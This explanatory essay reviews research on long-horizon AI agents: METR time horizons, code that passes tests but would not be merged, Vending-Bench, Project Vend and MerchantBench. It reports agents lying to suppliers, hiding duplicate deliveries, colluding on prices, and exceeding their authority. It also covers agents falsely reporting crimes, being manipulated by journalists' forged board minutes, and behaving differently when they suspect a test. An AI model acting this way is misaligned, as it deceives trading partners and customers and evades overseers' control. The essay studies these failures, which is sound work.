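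The following month, Ord accepted in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the failure rate probably was not constant. The table shows how much the choice of curve matters for an agent with a 50% horizon of one hour.

| Human time | Constant failure rate | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's logistic curve, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 minutes | 87% | 77% | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 71% | 63% | 65% |
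| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 23% |
| 8 hours | 0.4% | 9% | 14% |

Hamilton's data did not show which of the last two curves fits better overall, since each was the better fit for seven of the models. The curves diverge at high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve puts the 99% horizon at a twentieth of the logistic estimate. METR does not report a 99% horizon, since measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short. So nobody knows how long a task these agents could handle when the work has to be right 99 times in 100, as in paying suppliers.

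Hamilton interprets the falling failure rate as a sign that agents overcome problems and become less likely to fail as they go. METR's data are too indirect to support this, because they record only whether each run succeeded, not when it went wrong. A mix of easy and hard tasks can also produce a falling failure rate, even if agents never recover from problems.

### Messy tasks

METR's tasks are tidier than most work. They have clear instructions, they rarely penalize a single mistake, and almost nothing changes while the agent is thinking. To estimate how much this inflates agents' results, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 "messiness factors" that make real work harder. Examples are irreversible mistakes, a limited resource, an environment that changes on its own, opponents who exploit weak play, and no way to check an answer midway. Two contractors and a researcher marked which factors applied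 to each HCAST and RE-Bench task, and the task's messiness score was the number that applied.

Agents did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length would predict. Each additional point of messiness lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points, and messiness accounted for about a quarter of the variation that length did not explain. The estimated effect may be too high for other generations of models, because METR picked messiness factors it expected to trouble the agents of the time.

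Kwa and colleagues also found no sign that agents were improving more slowly on messy tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success rates on tasks shorter than an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both the messier and the cleaner half. If this holds for real work, agents will keep improving on messy tasks, though they will reach a given success rate later than on clean ones.

Even the messier half of the tasks was fairly tidy. The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16 and no task scored above 8, while METR estimated that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Running a shop would probably also score above 8, because money can run out, payments are hard to reverse, customers and suppliers act on their own, and a drop in sales may have nothing to do with the agent's last decision. METR's parallel trends are therefore weak evidence of how fast agents are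 improving at running a shop.

Messiness can also affect people and agents differently. In a task that involved finding a fact in a set of documents, METR gave the files meaningless names and removed the report's name from the question. People's average time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate improved from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact phrase "AR report", found nothing because the file used a slightly different name, and guessed. Without the phrase, it searched more widely.

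### Passing the tests and finishing the job

METR's tasks differ from real work partly because they are scored automatically, and in August 2025 METR's *Research Update* (2025) examined this difference separately. METR took 18 completed jobs from two large open-source software projects. The jobs had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours, averaging 1.3 hours. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a basic scaffold attempted each one. METR scored the results by running the human developer's tests, which the agent had not seen, and by having staff read a sample of the submissions to judge whether the project could accept them unchanged.

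The agent passed the tests in 38% of its runs, give or take 19 percentage points, which is close to what its one-hour horizon would predict. But none of the 15 submissions that METR staff read was ready to use. Four of them had passed all the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and one had a fault in its main function that the tests had missed. METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair a submission that had passed, about a third of the time the original job took.

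Fifteen submissions is a very small sample, since an agent that produced acceptable work 18% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting none out of 15. The two projects also have stricter standards than most software, the reviewers did not work on either project, and METR had done little to tune the agent. Most of the faults were ones an agent could fix if someone pointed them out. The study gives stronger evidence that agents left out parts of the job that no test covered than that they were unable to do them.

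METR thought that agents might be improving on these other parts of the job as fast as on the main function, but from a lower starting point. Its reviewers had seen partial progress on documentation and testing. This is uncertain because much of the recent progress came from training on tasks that a program can score, which does little to reward clear documentation. METR expected the gap to matter less if language models became able to judge quality well enough to provide that reward.

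In a larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (March 2026), four open-source maintainers judged 296 patches, or proposed code changes, to their own projects. The patches were written by five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real issues from open-source projects, and were much smaller than those in the first study. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a patch. They approved only 68% of 47 human patches that the projects had already accepted, so METR scaled the models' results to that figure.

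After this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the pass rate on the automatic tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed. Some had poor style, but others broke other parts of the code or did not solve the problem. The agents had only one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments. METR does not claim that agents cannot meet the maintainers' standards.

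The approval rate also rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score (standard error 5.5). When METR counted only models that were the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points (standard error 12.1). These results are weak evidence that the gap is widening, and they do not show whether agents are catching up on the parts of a job that automated tests do not check.

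## 2025: agents run vending machines, simulated and real

Running a shop has most of the messy features that METR's tasks lack. In February 2025 the founders of Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems for safety, built *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), a benchmark in which agents run a simulated vending machine. They kept each decision simple so that failures would mostly reflect poor long-term coherence rather than the difficulty of any one step.

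### How Vending-Bench works

The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for the machine. It finds wholesalers through web search and emails them its orders. A language model writes their replies, using information about the real companies. The goods reach a storage room a few days later. The agent must instruct a sub-agent, which stands in for a human helper, to fill the machine, set prices and collect the cash. Most tool calls advance the clock by five minutes to five hours, and one tool skips to the next morning. A formula computes each day's sales from the prices, weekday, season, weather and choice of products.

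At each step the model receives only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, but it can save information in a scratchpad and two databases. A run lasts 2,000 messages, but ends early if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. A message without a tool request ends the loop in Codex, whereas the Vending-Bench scaffold responds by telling the agent to continue, so the agent cannot simply stop.

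The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting cash and unsold stock at wholesale price. Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. For comparison, one person new to the task did the agent's job for five hours through a chat window.

| Operator | Average net worth | Worst run | Average days until sales stopped | Average days until the memory was full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
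| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Person (one run) | $844 | $844 | still selling at day 67 | – |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $420 | 71 | 57 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $572 | $476 | 15 | 9 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | $338 | $157 | 50 | 47 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned far more than the person on average, but it made money in only three of its five runs and sold nothing in its worst. In its best run, it tracked the stock and daily sales of every product and found that sales were higher at weekends, which the person had missed. But it kept ordering new goods when it could have refilled the machine from storage, and it never read back the long summaries it wrote in its scratchpad every day.

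The human score is a weak baseline because it comes from one session that covered 67 simulated days. The person gained about $5 a day. The average o3-mini run sold goods for 86 days and gained $407. That is less than $5 a day, so o3-mini finished ahead only because it had more time.

Most agents were also doing very little by the end. All the main models used their tools much less after about day 120. When Backlund and Petersson removed the daily fee for GPT-4o mini, the model didn't sell more. It tended to skip to the next day over and over.

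### From a delivery date to the FBI

Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest run lasted about 18 simulated days and 1,076 messages. It went wrong as follows.

1. The agent ordered stock, and the supplier's confirmation gave an expected delivery date.
2. On the morning of that date, the agent assumed that the goods had arrived. In the simulation, deliveries could come later in the day.
3. It told the sub-agent to fill the machine. The sub-agent reported errors, because the goods were not in storage.
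4. The agent treated the errors as a system failure and did not simply check again later. It also got a rule wrong. It believed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. It still had most of its $500.
5. Around message 190 it began searching for emergency contacts, and it emailed executives who did not exist. At message 245 it announced that it was closing the business.
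6. The simulation went on charging $2 a day. At message 311 the agent complained of unauthorized fees, and at message 359 it reported a "cyber financial crime" to the FBI.
7. The scaffold kept telling it to continue. It replied that the business was dead, then wrote mock legal notices and a declaration that the business was physically impossible. Its last message was empty.

The "crime" had cost the agent $24 by its own count. At any point before it closed the business, it could have ended the crisis by checking its storage again. This kind of failure doesn't match the p^n model, in which each step is equally likely to go wrong. One false belief made nearly every later step wrong, and the agent interpreted each new piece of evidence, such as the continuing fee, to fit that belief.

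Backlund and Petersson found that several other models misread deliveries in the same way but reacted differently. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent looked for someone to fix the problem and later began writing its tool calls as ordinary text, so it did nothing for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku checked its storage once, before the goods arrived, and then accused the supplier of keeping its money. It wrote to the supplier daily, shortened its deadlines from 30 days to one second, and demanded $30,926.50 over an order worth $272.50.

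A few runs recovered. In one, Gemini 2.0 Flash gave up at message 245 and at one point asked for permission to search for cat videos. More than 800 messages later, it noticed that the delivery email was dated after its failed attempt to restock. It tried again and made some sales.

### Did the agents run out of memory?

Backlund and Petersson concluded that growing input could not be the only cause of the breakdowns. Across the nine models, the average day on which a model's 30,000-token memory filled up correlated only weakly (0.167) with the average day on which it stopped selling. Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its memory was full, while Haiku stopped 24 days before its memory filled up. All the models could also accept at least 100,000 tokens, so the scaffold never came close to their limits.

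That conclusion holds, but the correlation adds little support for it. The correlation depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, whose memory took 111 days to fill. Among the other eight models, it is 0.81. The higher figure doesn't prove that a full memory causes breakdowns, because a model that does little each day takes longer both to fill its memory and to run out of stock.

The test also can't rule out forgetting as a cause of the failures. Once the memory is full, the scaffold drops the oldest text at every step, and seven of the nine models stopped selling after that point on average. However, the misread deliveries probably did not come from forgetting, because the supplier's confirmation was only a few days old when the agent misjudged it. GPT-4o mini also did worse with 60,000 tokens of memory than with 10,000.

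### Project Vend: a real shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs then tried the same job with real customers. In the first phase of *Project Vend*, which Anthropic described in June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge with some baskets on top and a tablet for payment. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack. It could search the web, keep notes and email Andon Labs, whose staff stocked the shop and, without the agent's knowledge, also acted as its wholesaler.

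Claudius was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, such as a Dutch brand of chocolate milk, and it refused to sell harmful items. It was bad at pricing. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3.00 beside a staff fridge that held the same drink for free, and continued even after a customer pointed this out. During the month, it raised only one price because of high demand, increasing a type of citrus fruit from $2.50 to $2.95. For a time, it told customers to send payments to an account it had made up.

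Customers easily talked the agent into discounts. It handed out discount codes, let other people use them to lower prices it had already quoted, and gave some items away. When an employee asked why it gave a 25% discount to Anthropic staff, who were nearly all of its customers, it agreed that this was a problem. It announced that it would eliminate discount codes but was offering them again within days.

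One employee asked for a tungsten cube as a joke, and others followed. Claudius quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, bought a large number of them, and sold many at a loss. The shop lost money overall, and its net value fell most steeply when Claudius bought and resold the cubes. Anthropic charted the net value but did not state a closing balance.

On March 31, Claudius described a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" from Andon Labs, who did not exist. When a real employee corrected it, it threatened to find another restocking service and claimed to have signed its contract in person at 742 Evergreen Terrace, the family's address in *The Simpsons*. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that it had no body, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It went back to work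 after identifying the date as April Fool's Day and recording in its notes an imaginary meeting in which security staff explained that someone had modified it as a joke.

Claudius therefore recovered by replacing one false belief with another. Anthropic does not know what caused the confusion or why it ended. It notes that the setup misled Claudius in some ways. For example, Claudius had been told it was using email when it was using Slack.

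Anthropic thought better tools and instructions would fix many of these mistakes, and that stronger models would also help. It also suspected that Claude's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines in offices at several companies. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) counts more than $14,000 in sales with six different models, but no agent had made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent, running on the newer Claude Sonnet 4, launched a "happy hour" in which everything cost $1, and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck at that price. It canceled the happy-hour orders after someone asked whether the offer made financial sense. The same agent also sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let the customer pay the $1,000 out of the credit.

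The report also describes escalating language like that in Haiku's emails. In one case, after waiting half an hour for Andon Labs to handle some refunds, a supervising agent filled its reasoning with phrases such as "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created a series of pointless notes and tasks.

### Phase two: new models, new tools and a supervisor

In December 2025 Anthropic's *Project Vend* reported on a second phase. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and later on Sonnet 4.5. It could use a web browser to compare prices, keep records on customers and suppliers, set itself reminders and collect payment before placing an order. Its inventory list showed what it had paid for each item. Anthropic also required it to look up costs and delivery times before it answered a request for a new product. A human still had to approve purchases.

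Anthropic added two more agents. One, Clothius, designed and sold T-shirts, stress balls and other branded goods. The other, Seymour Cash, acted as chief executive. It set sales targets for Claudius and decided whether to grant Claudius's requests for special deals.

Anthropic reports that the shop mostly stopped having weeks with a negative profit margin while it grew to two machines in San Francisco and one each in New York and London. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, Anthropic's chart shows heavy losses in April and May and a profit in every week from October. Stress balls earned a margin of more than 40%, while hats with the shop's name on them sold at a loss of about 50%.

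Seymour Cash probably didn't contribute much to this. After it arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both cost the shop the full price of the sale. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. In one message, it miscalculated the gap to a $15,000 revenue target as $12,287.25 instead of the $12,350.80 implied by its own figures. Some nights the two agents sent each other messages about "eternal transcendence" until morning, which Anthropic eventually stopped with firmer instructions.

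Anthropic attributes Cash's weaknesses partly to its use of the same model as Claudius. A second agent catches fewer errors if it tends to make the same ones. Clothius worked better, and Anthropic thinks this was partly because its job was clearly separate.

Both agents still believed almost anything a customer told them. An engineer proposed fixing a price now for onions to be delivered in January, and the agents were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. When someone reported shoplifting, Claudius offered that person a security guard job at $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage, although it had no authority to hire anyone. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence to have the support of a whole department. Claudius eventually announced that a staff member named Mihir was the new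 chief executive, and the people running the experiment had to reverse the decision.

### The Wall Street Journal's trial

In mid-November 2025 Anthropic put a vending machine in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom for three weeks. The reporter Joanna Stern, whose article To Vima republished, stocked the machine. It had no sensors, so she also recorded what was inside. The agent running it started with $1,000, according to Futurism.

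The first version ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It kept to its rules while only a few people were talking to it, but then nearly 70 journalists joined the chat. One of them persuaded the agent, over more than 140 messages, that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, and it announced a day of free goods. Another invented a company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat, accused the agent of breaking it, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. The agent then set every price to zero. It also approved the purchase of a PlayStation 5, a live fish and several bottles of wine, and gave them all away. By then it was more than $1,000 in the red.

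After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 with Seymour Cash as supervisor. For a while this version rejected price cuts and special requests. Then the journalist behind the Soviet story produced forged documents: a company charter and minutes in which a board suspended Cash's authority and all for-profit sales. Claudius passed the news to Cash, who accepted it after some discussion, and everything was free again.

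Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius lost track of its goals because its context window filled up with instructions and conversation. Laboratory studies in 2025 and 2026 looked at such goal drift under more controlled conditions. A full context window could help explain the first collapse, which followed days of argument, but it explains the second less convincingly. An agent that cannot check whether a document is real could accept a forgery in the first minute of a conversation, however large its context window. A scaffold that let only named people suspend sales would have stopped the forgery with either model.

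The Journal's staff were trying to break the system, as Anthropic had hoped, and the model had fewer safeguards than the public version of Claude. Ordinary customers would be less inventive, but a shop open to the public could lose its stock to just a few people like the Journal's staff.

### Was it the model or the tools?

Project Vend's results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the better model and how much from the better tools. Between the spring's losses and the autumn's profits, Anthropic changed the model twice, rewrote the instructions, added tools and agents, and opened new locations. Andon Labs bought a laser engraver, which made some of the tungsten cubes profitable. The employees who were its customers also grew tired of asking for discounts. Anthropic says there was no clean break between the phases because it kept adjusting the setup throughout.

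Anthropic counts the required price checks among the changes that helped most, which is plausible because an agent that can always see what it paid is less likely to sell at a loss by accident. Claude Sonnet 4 made the Cybertruck offer, which also suggests that a newer model alone was not enough. But Andon Labs' machines were not a controlled comparison either.

In the Journal's trial, the customers and the machine stayed the same, but Anthropic again changed the model and added the supervisor at the same time. To separate their effects, it would have had to run the old model with the supervisor and the new model without it.

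### Vending-Bench 2

Andon Labs' next simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, released in November 2025, tests different models in the same setup. It uses lessons from the real machines to make the simulated business harder. Some suppliers quote absurd prices or change the terms after making an attractive offer, and even honest ones bargain. Deliveries arrive late, reliable suppliers go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The agent still starts with $500 and pays $2 a day, but it has better tools for notes and reminders.

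Every run now covers a simulated year, which takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages, unless the agent goes bankrupt first. The agent is scored only on its bank balance on the last day, and is told so. Scores are therefore not comparable with those of the first version, which counted unsold stock and stopped after 2,000 messages.

When the benchmark came out, Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with an average of about $5,500. By late September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the best average, $15,515. The table combines Andon Labs' leaderboard with the scores added in its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). Each figure is an average of five or six runs.

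| Model series | Average final balance, from older to newer models |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT | GPT-5.5 $7,524; GPT-5.6 Sol $9,619; GPT-6 Astra $15,515; GPT-6 Sol $14,428 |
| Claude Opus | Opus 4.6 $8,018; Opus 4.7 $10,937; Opus 5 $11,182; Opus 5.5 $9,235 |
| Grok | Grok 4.3 $35; Grok 4.5 $3,887; Grok 4.6 $9,047; Grok 4.7 $10,537 |

Andon Labs fits a straight line to the record scores and finds a gain of $822 a month. The models all do the same job in the same simulation, so these scores are much better evidence than Project Vend that newer models run a business better. Andon Labs reports that the best models find good prices by bargaining or changing suppliers, and that they use their tools at a steady rate all year, whereas models in the first Vending-Bench tended to stop working.

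Opus 5.5 earned less than the two Opus models before it, though the averages are uncertain by $1,000 to $2,000. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks benchmarks, cites Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year. GPT-6 Astra earned a quarter of that. If the record kept rising by $822 a month, it would take almost five more years to reach $63,000. Nobody has published a human run of the full year, so that estimate is less certain than the models' scores.

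The agents in these simulations have nearly the opposite fault to Claudius. Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 refuse customers' refunds, and both lie to suppliers. Opus 5.5 once multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its last distributor had charged those lower prices. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that a supplier had never charged it for. Grok 4.7 wrote a policy of hiding duplicate deliveries into its notes, which could guide its later decisions. Andon Labs counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window or the model's reasoning shows that it invented the number, so the lies are not memory errors.

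The change may come partly from the instructions, which reward only the final balance. It doesn't show that the new models could resist the kind of manipulation attempted in a newsroom, because simulated customers complain and ask for refunds but don't spend days forging board minutes.

In Vending-Bench Arena, a competitive version of Vending-Bench, several agents run machines at the same location and can email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. Opus 5 proposed or joined price-fixing deals in all six of its games. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Sol won three of its four games against Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 and finished with an average of $10,530, about $2,400 more than Opus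 5.5.

A newer result raises doubts about what the scores measure. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report on a post by Andon Labs, Claude Fable 5.2 came only twelfth in November 2026. It suspected throughout the simulated year that it was taking a test. It recalled from the original paper that each product had a reference price and a base level of sales, and it took a supplier's bankruptcy for a trap. Its orders were too small for wholesale prices, and it bargained weakly. Some of its suspicion was justified, since the simulation contains dishonest suppliers. But the low rank may reflect how the model behaves when it thinks it is in a test, and it could do better or worse in a real shop. Agents faced real customers again in 2026, in a shop, a café and the online businesses of Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*.

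### MerchantBench

*MerchantBench* (Shi, Tao and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated business that Andon Labs did not design. Several of the researchers work at the Chinese company Alibaba, and the simulation uses 98,843 products and a year of demand data from 1688, Alibaba's wholesale site. The agent runs an online store for 365 days and acts up to twice a day. It starts with 2,000 yuan in cash and a 1,000-yuan deposit, and can list 50 products at a time. The store holds no stock. When a customer orders something, the store pays the supplier at once but receives the customer's money only some time after delivery. Refunds and bad reviews also come late, so the agent has to connect them to its earlier choices.

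Shi and colleagues ran eight models in two scaffolds, three times each. ReAct gives the model little more than the store's 26 tools, while Hermes adds tools for planning, memory, running code and saving procedures. Project Vend lacked this kind of comparison.

| Model | Average final assets with ReAct (thousand yuan) | With Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 40.9 | 52.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.9 | 35.6 |
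| GLM-5.2 | 25.7 | 42.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25.0 | 24.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 20.7 | 29.4 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 20.7 | 59.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 14.5 | 24.7 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6.6 | 16.7 |

Both the model and the scaffold made a large difference. Hermes raised final assets by 53% on average across the eight models, but the effect ranged from a slight decrease for Kimi K2.6 to nearly a tripling for Qwen3.7-Max. With ReAct, the best model earned about six times as much as the worst. A company that tested only one scaffold could choose the wrong model. Results for Qwen3.7-Max, which Alibaba also makes, varied widely across its three Hermes runs, so its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol could be luck. Hermes adds several tools at once, and the experiment doesn't show which ones helped.

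Three people with no experience of online selling averaged 217,600 yuan, and the best combination of model and scaffold earned 27.3% of that. A simple program that checked the store daily and filled empty places from a market report earned 24,500 yuan, which was more than six of the 16 combinations earned.

Several agents gradually stopped working, much like those in the first Vending-Bench. With ReAct, Qwen3.7-Max was active in 68% of its decision periods in the first quarter and 23% in the last. In one run, Kimi K2.6 decided on day 104 that the store could not recover. It then did nothing in 355 of the remaining 523 periods, although it still had useful options.

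False beliefs also lasted for months. In one run, Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that removing weak products would send more customers to the rest. This could not work because each product in the simulation has its own demand, but the agent cut its range from 47 products on day 54 to three on day 322. Qwen3.7-Max once misremembered the length of the year and stopped adding products on day 282, with 83 days left. It noticed the mistake only when the year did not end on the day it expected. Both runs used Hermes, whose memory tools did not prevent the errors.

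Giving up and forgetting explain only part of the gap between the agents and the people. With ReAct, GPT-5.6 Sol stayed active throughout the year, kept all 50 places filled and made 7,257 tool calls, not far below the human average of 8,311. Yet it received only 996 orders, compared with 9,442 for the people, and ended with less than a fifth of their assets, because it was much worse at choosing what to sell. The people moved to more expensive products as they earned more, went back to cheaper ones when an experiment failed, and followed the seasons better.

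*E-Commerce Bench* (2026) runs 18 models five times each through another simulated year of online retail. GPT-5.6 Sol again did well, making the most money and multiplying its starting money by about 14. But four models went bankrupt in some of their runs. GPT-5.5 did so in two runs, as early as day 17, before any customer's payment had reached its account. The benchmark also scores separate skills, and GPT-5.6 Sol came 16th out of 18 at avoiding fraud.

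## 2025 and 2026: why one mistake leads to more and why agents rarely undo it

In MerchantBench, one false belief led an agent to remove nearly all of its products over about nine months. A run like that cannot show how much damage the first mistake did, because nobody knows how the run would have gone without it. To study the effect of early mistakes, some researchers gave models tasks so simple that every step has one right answer, while others marked each step of realistic runs as right or wrong.

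### A task that needs no planning

Sinha and colleagues tested whether a model can carry out a long plan that it didn't have to make itself. They gave the model a list of common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The list contained all the knowledge the model needed, and each word determined its next step.

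They tested open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 series with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training, a rough measure of its size). The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A model with a constant 99% chance of getting each turn right would have had about a 50% chance of getting through 69.

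Larger models lasted much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge. A 12-billion-parameter Gemma model did only slightly better when it answered each turn many times and took the majority answer, which was not enough to make up for its smaller size.

Accuracy per turn also fell as a run went on. This could have been because the text was getting longer, or because it contained more of the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. The smaller models still did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 when the history was entirely correct, so length alone did some harm. Adding wrong answers to the history lowered their accuracy further.

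Models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they made more mistakes when it contained errors. Larger models therefore solved the problem of length, at least up to 100 turns, but not the effect of earlier mistakes, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning. They attribute this effect to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way. A text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

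### What reasoning before each step changes

The effect disappeared in Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting an ordinary model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. The Qwen3 models had learned to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. That training may have weakened their tendency to continue whatever came before.

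Sinha and colleagues offer a second explanation, which is less encouraging for agents. The software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. A model that doesn't use its past answers can't copy the mistakes in them. But an agent running a shop has to consult its past actions to avoid duplicating orders.

Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without it. GPT-5 with reasoning could add 2,176 with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

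Simpler remedies had mixed results. Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck the total in every turn. This helped the Gemma models at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself. Showing a model only its most recent turns worked better, because the latest total contains everything the task requires from earlier turns. This may not work as well for an agent running a shop, which may still need a supplier's email from three months ago.

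Sinha and colleagues also read failed runs that other researchers had annotated. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, 33% on the shopping benchmark WebShop and 48% in the household games of ALFWorld. These figures are rough, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be copying its earlier error or may have the same wrong belief each time.

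### Finding the first mistake in realistic runs

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 runs on three kinds of task. The tasks were fixing issues in software projects (565 runs), doing jobs by typing commands in a Linux terminal (1,851) and analyzing biological data (102). The software and terminal runs used models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5. Some of the biology runs used newer models, up to GPT-5.5.

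A step counted as a mistake if it changed something, was wrong given what the agent knew at the time, and led away from a solution. Two people independently looked for the first mistake in each run, and a third settled disagreements. The first two agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.77 on whether a run contained a mistake and 0.73 on where it was (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect). At least in the biology runs, the annotators saw suggestions from a language model, which may have made them agree more often. For the software and terminal runs, Rahman and colleagues also had labels for every later step, which they took from existing datasets and checked.

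Agents made a first mistake in about 1,120 runs and still solved the task in 30.5% of them. In 38.5%, the agent's reasoning never acknowledged the mistake. When agents did notice a mistake, an error message had usually alerted them. They caught one without such help in only about one run in seven.

Errors of reasoning and planning were the most common first mistakes, at 46%. Invalid commands, repeated actions and other faulty actions made up only 24% of first mistakes but 45% of all mistakes. One reasoning error can lead to many faulty actions, as when an agent wrongly assumes a program is installed and then issues a series of commands that fail.

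This account does not cover 588 of the failed runs, or about 43%, because the annotators could not single out a decisive mistake in them. Rahman and colleagues think these runs went wrong gradually, through several weak decisions.

### Bursts of errors

The labels also show how much one error raises the chance of the next. In the table below, the first two rows and the last come from Rahman and colleagues. The other two follow from treating the run as a two-state chain, in which the chance of a wrong step depends only on whether the previous step was wrong.

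| | Software | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Next step wrong after a correct step | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Next step wrong after a wrong step | 40.4% | 58.1% |
| Share of steps wrong in the long run | 4.8% | 11.2% |
| Average length of a burst of wrong steps | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Runs with a first mistake that still solve the task | 72% | 19% |

If a is the chance of an error after a correct step and b the chance after a wrong one, the long-run share of wrong steps w must satisfy

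w = a(1 − w) + bw, so w = a / (a + 1 − b)

For software, the share of wrong steps is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.596), or 4.8%. A burst continues with probability b after each wrong step, so its average length is 1 / (1 − b). If wrong steps were just as common but independent, bursts would average only about 1.1 steps in either kind of work.

The calculated shares are close to the actual ones, 4.3% and 10.9%, but this was almost guaranteed because the error rates came from the same steps. A better test is the share of runs with no wrong steps. For a run of average length, about 30 steps, the chain predicts a share of 40% for software runs and 20% for terminal runs. The actual shares were 54% and 55%.

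The most likely reason is that some tasks were much easier than others, as with METR's tasks. A wrong step is partly a sign that the task is hard, in which case the next step is more likely to be wrong anyway. This probably explains only part of the jump. In runs with at least one mistake, roughly 20% of the software steps and 31% of the terminal steps after the first mistake were wrong. If those errors had fallen at random, steps right after a wrong step would have been wrong at about the same rates, but the actual rates were 40% and 58%. Sinha and colleagues' experiment gives clearer evidence because they planted errors in the same task and could rule out differences in difficulty.

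### Why correct steps don't repair the first mistake

A burst of errors in terminal work lasts 2.4 steps on average, so agents usually return to correct steps quickly. Yet they failed the task in 81% of the terminal runs that contained a mistake.

Each label covers a single step, and a step can be correct while damage from an earlier mistake remains. If a shop agent orders too many cans and then answers a customer correctly, the chain would count it as back in the good state, even though the extra cans are still on their way. About 84% of the failed software and terminal runs ended on a step that looked correct.

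Miranda's proposed test of LeCun's argument, a two-state chain, needs labels that record whether the agent can still finish the task from its current state. The labels from Rahman and colleagues don't record this, but they do show that both of LeCun's simplifying assumptions are wrong for these agents and make his formula too pessimistic. If errors were independent, as he assumes, the same overall error rates would leave only about 27% of software runs and 3% of terminal runs free of errors after 30 steps. The actual figures were 54% and 55%. He also assumes that errors are permanent, but agents solved some tasks despite a first mistake.

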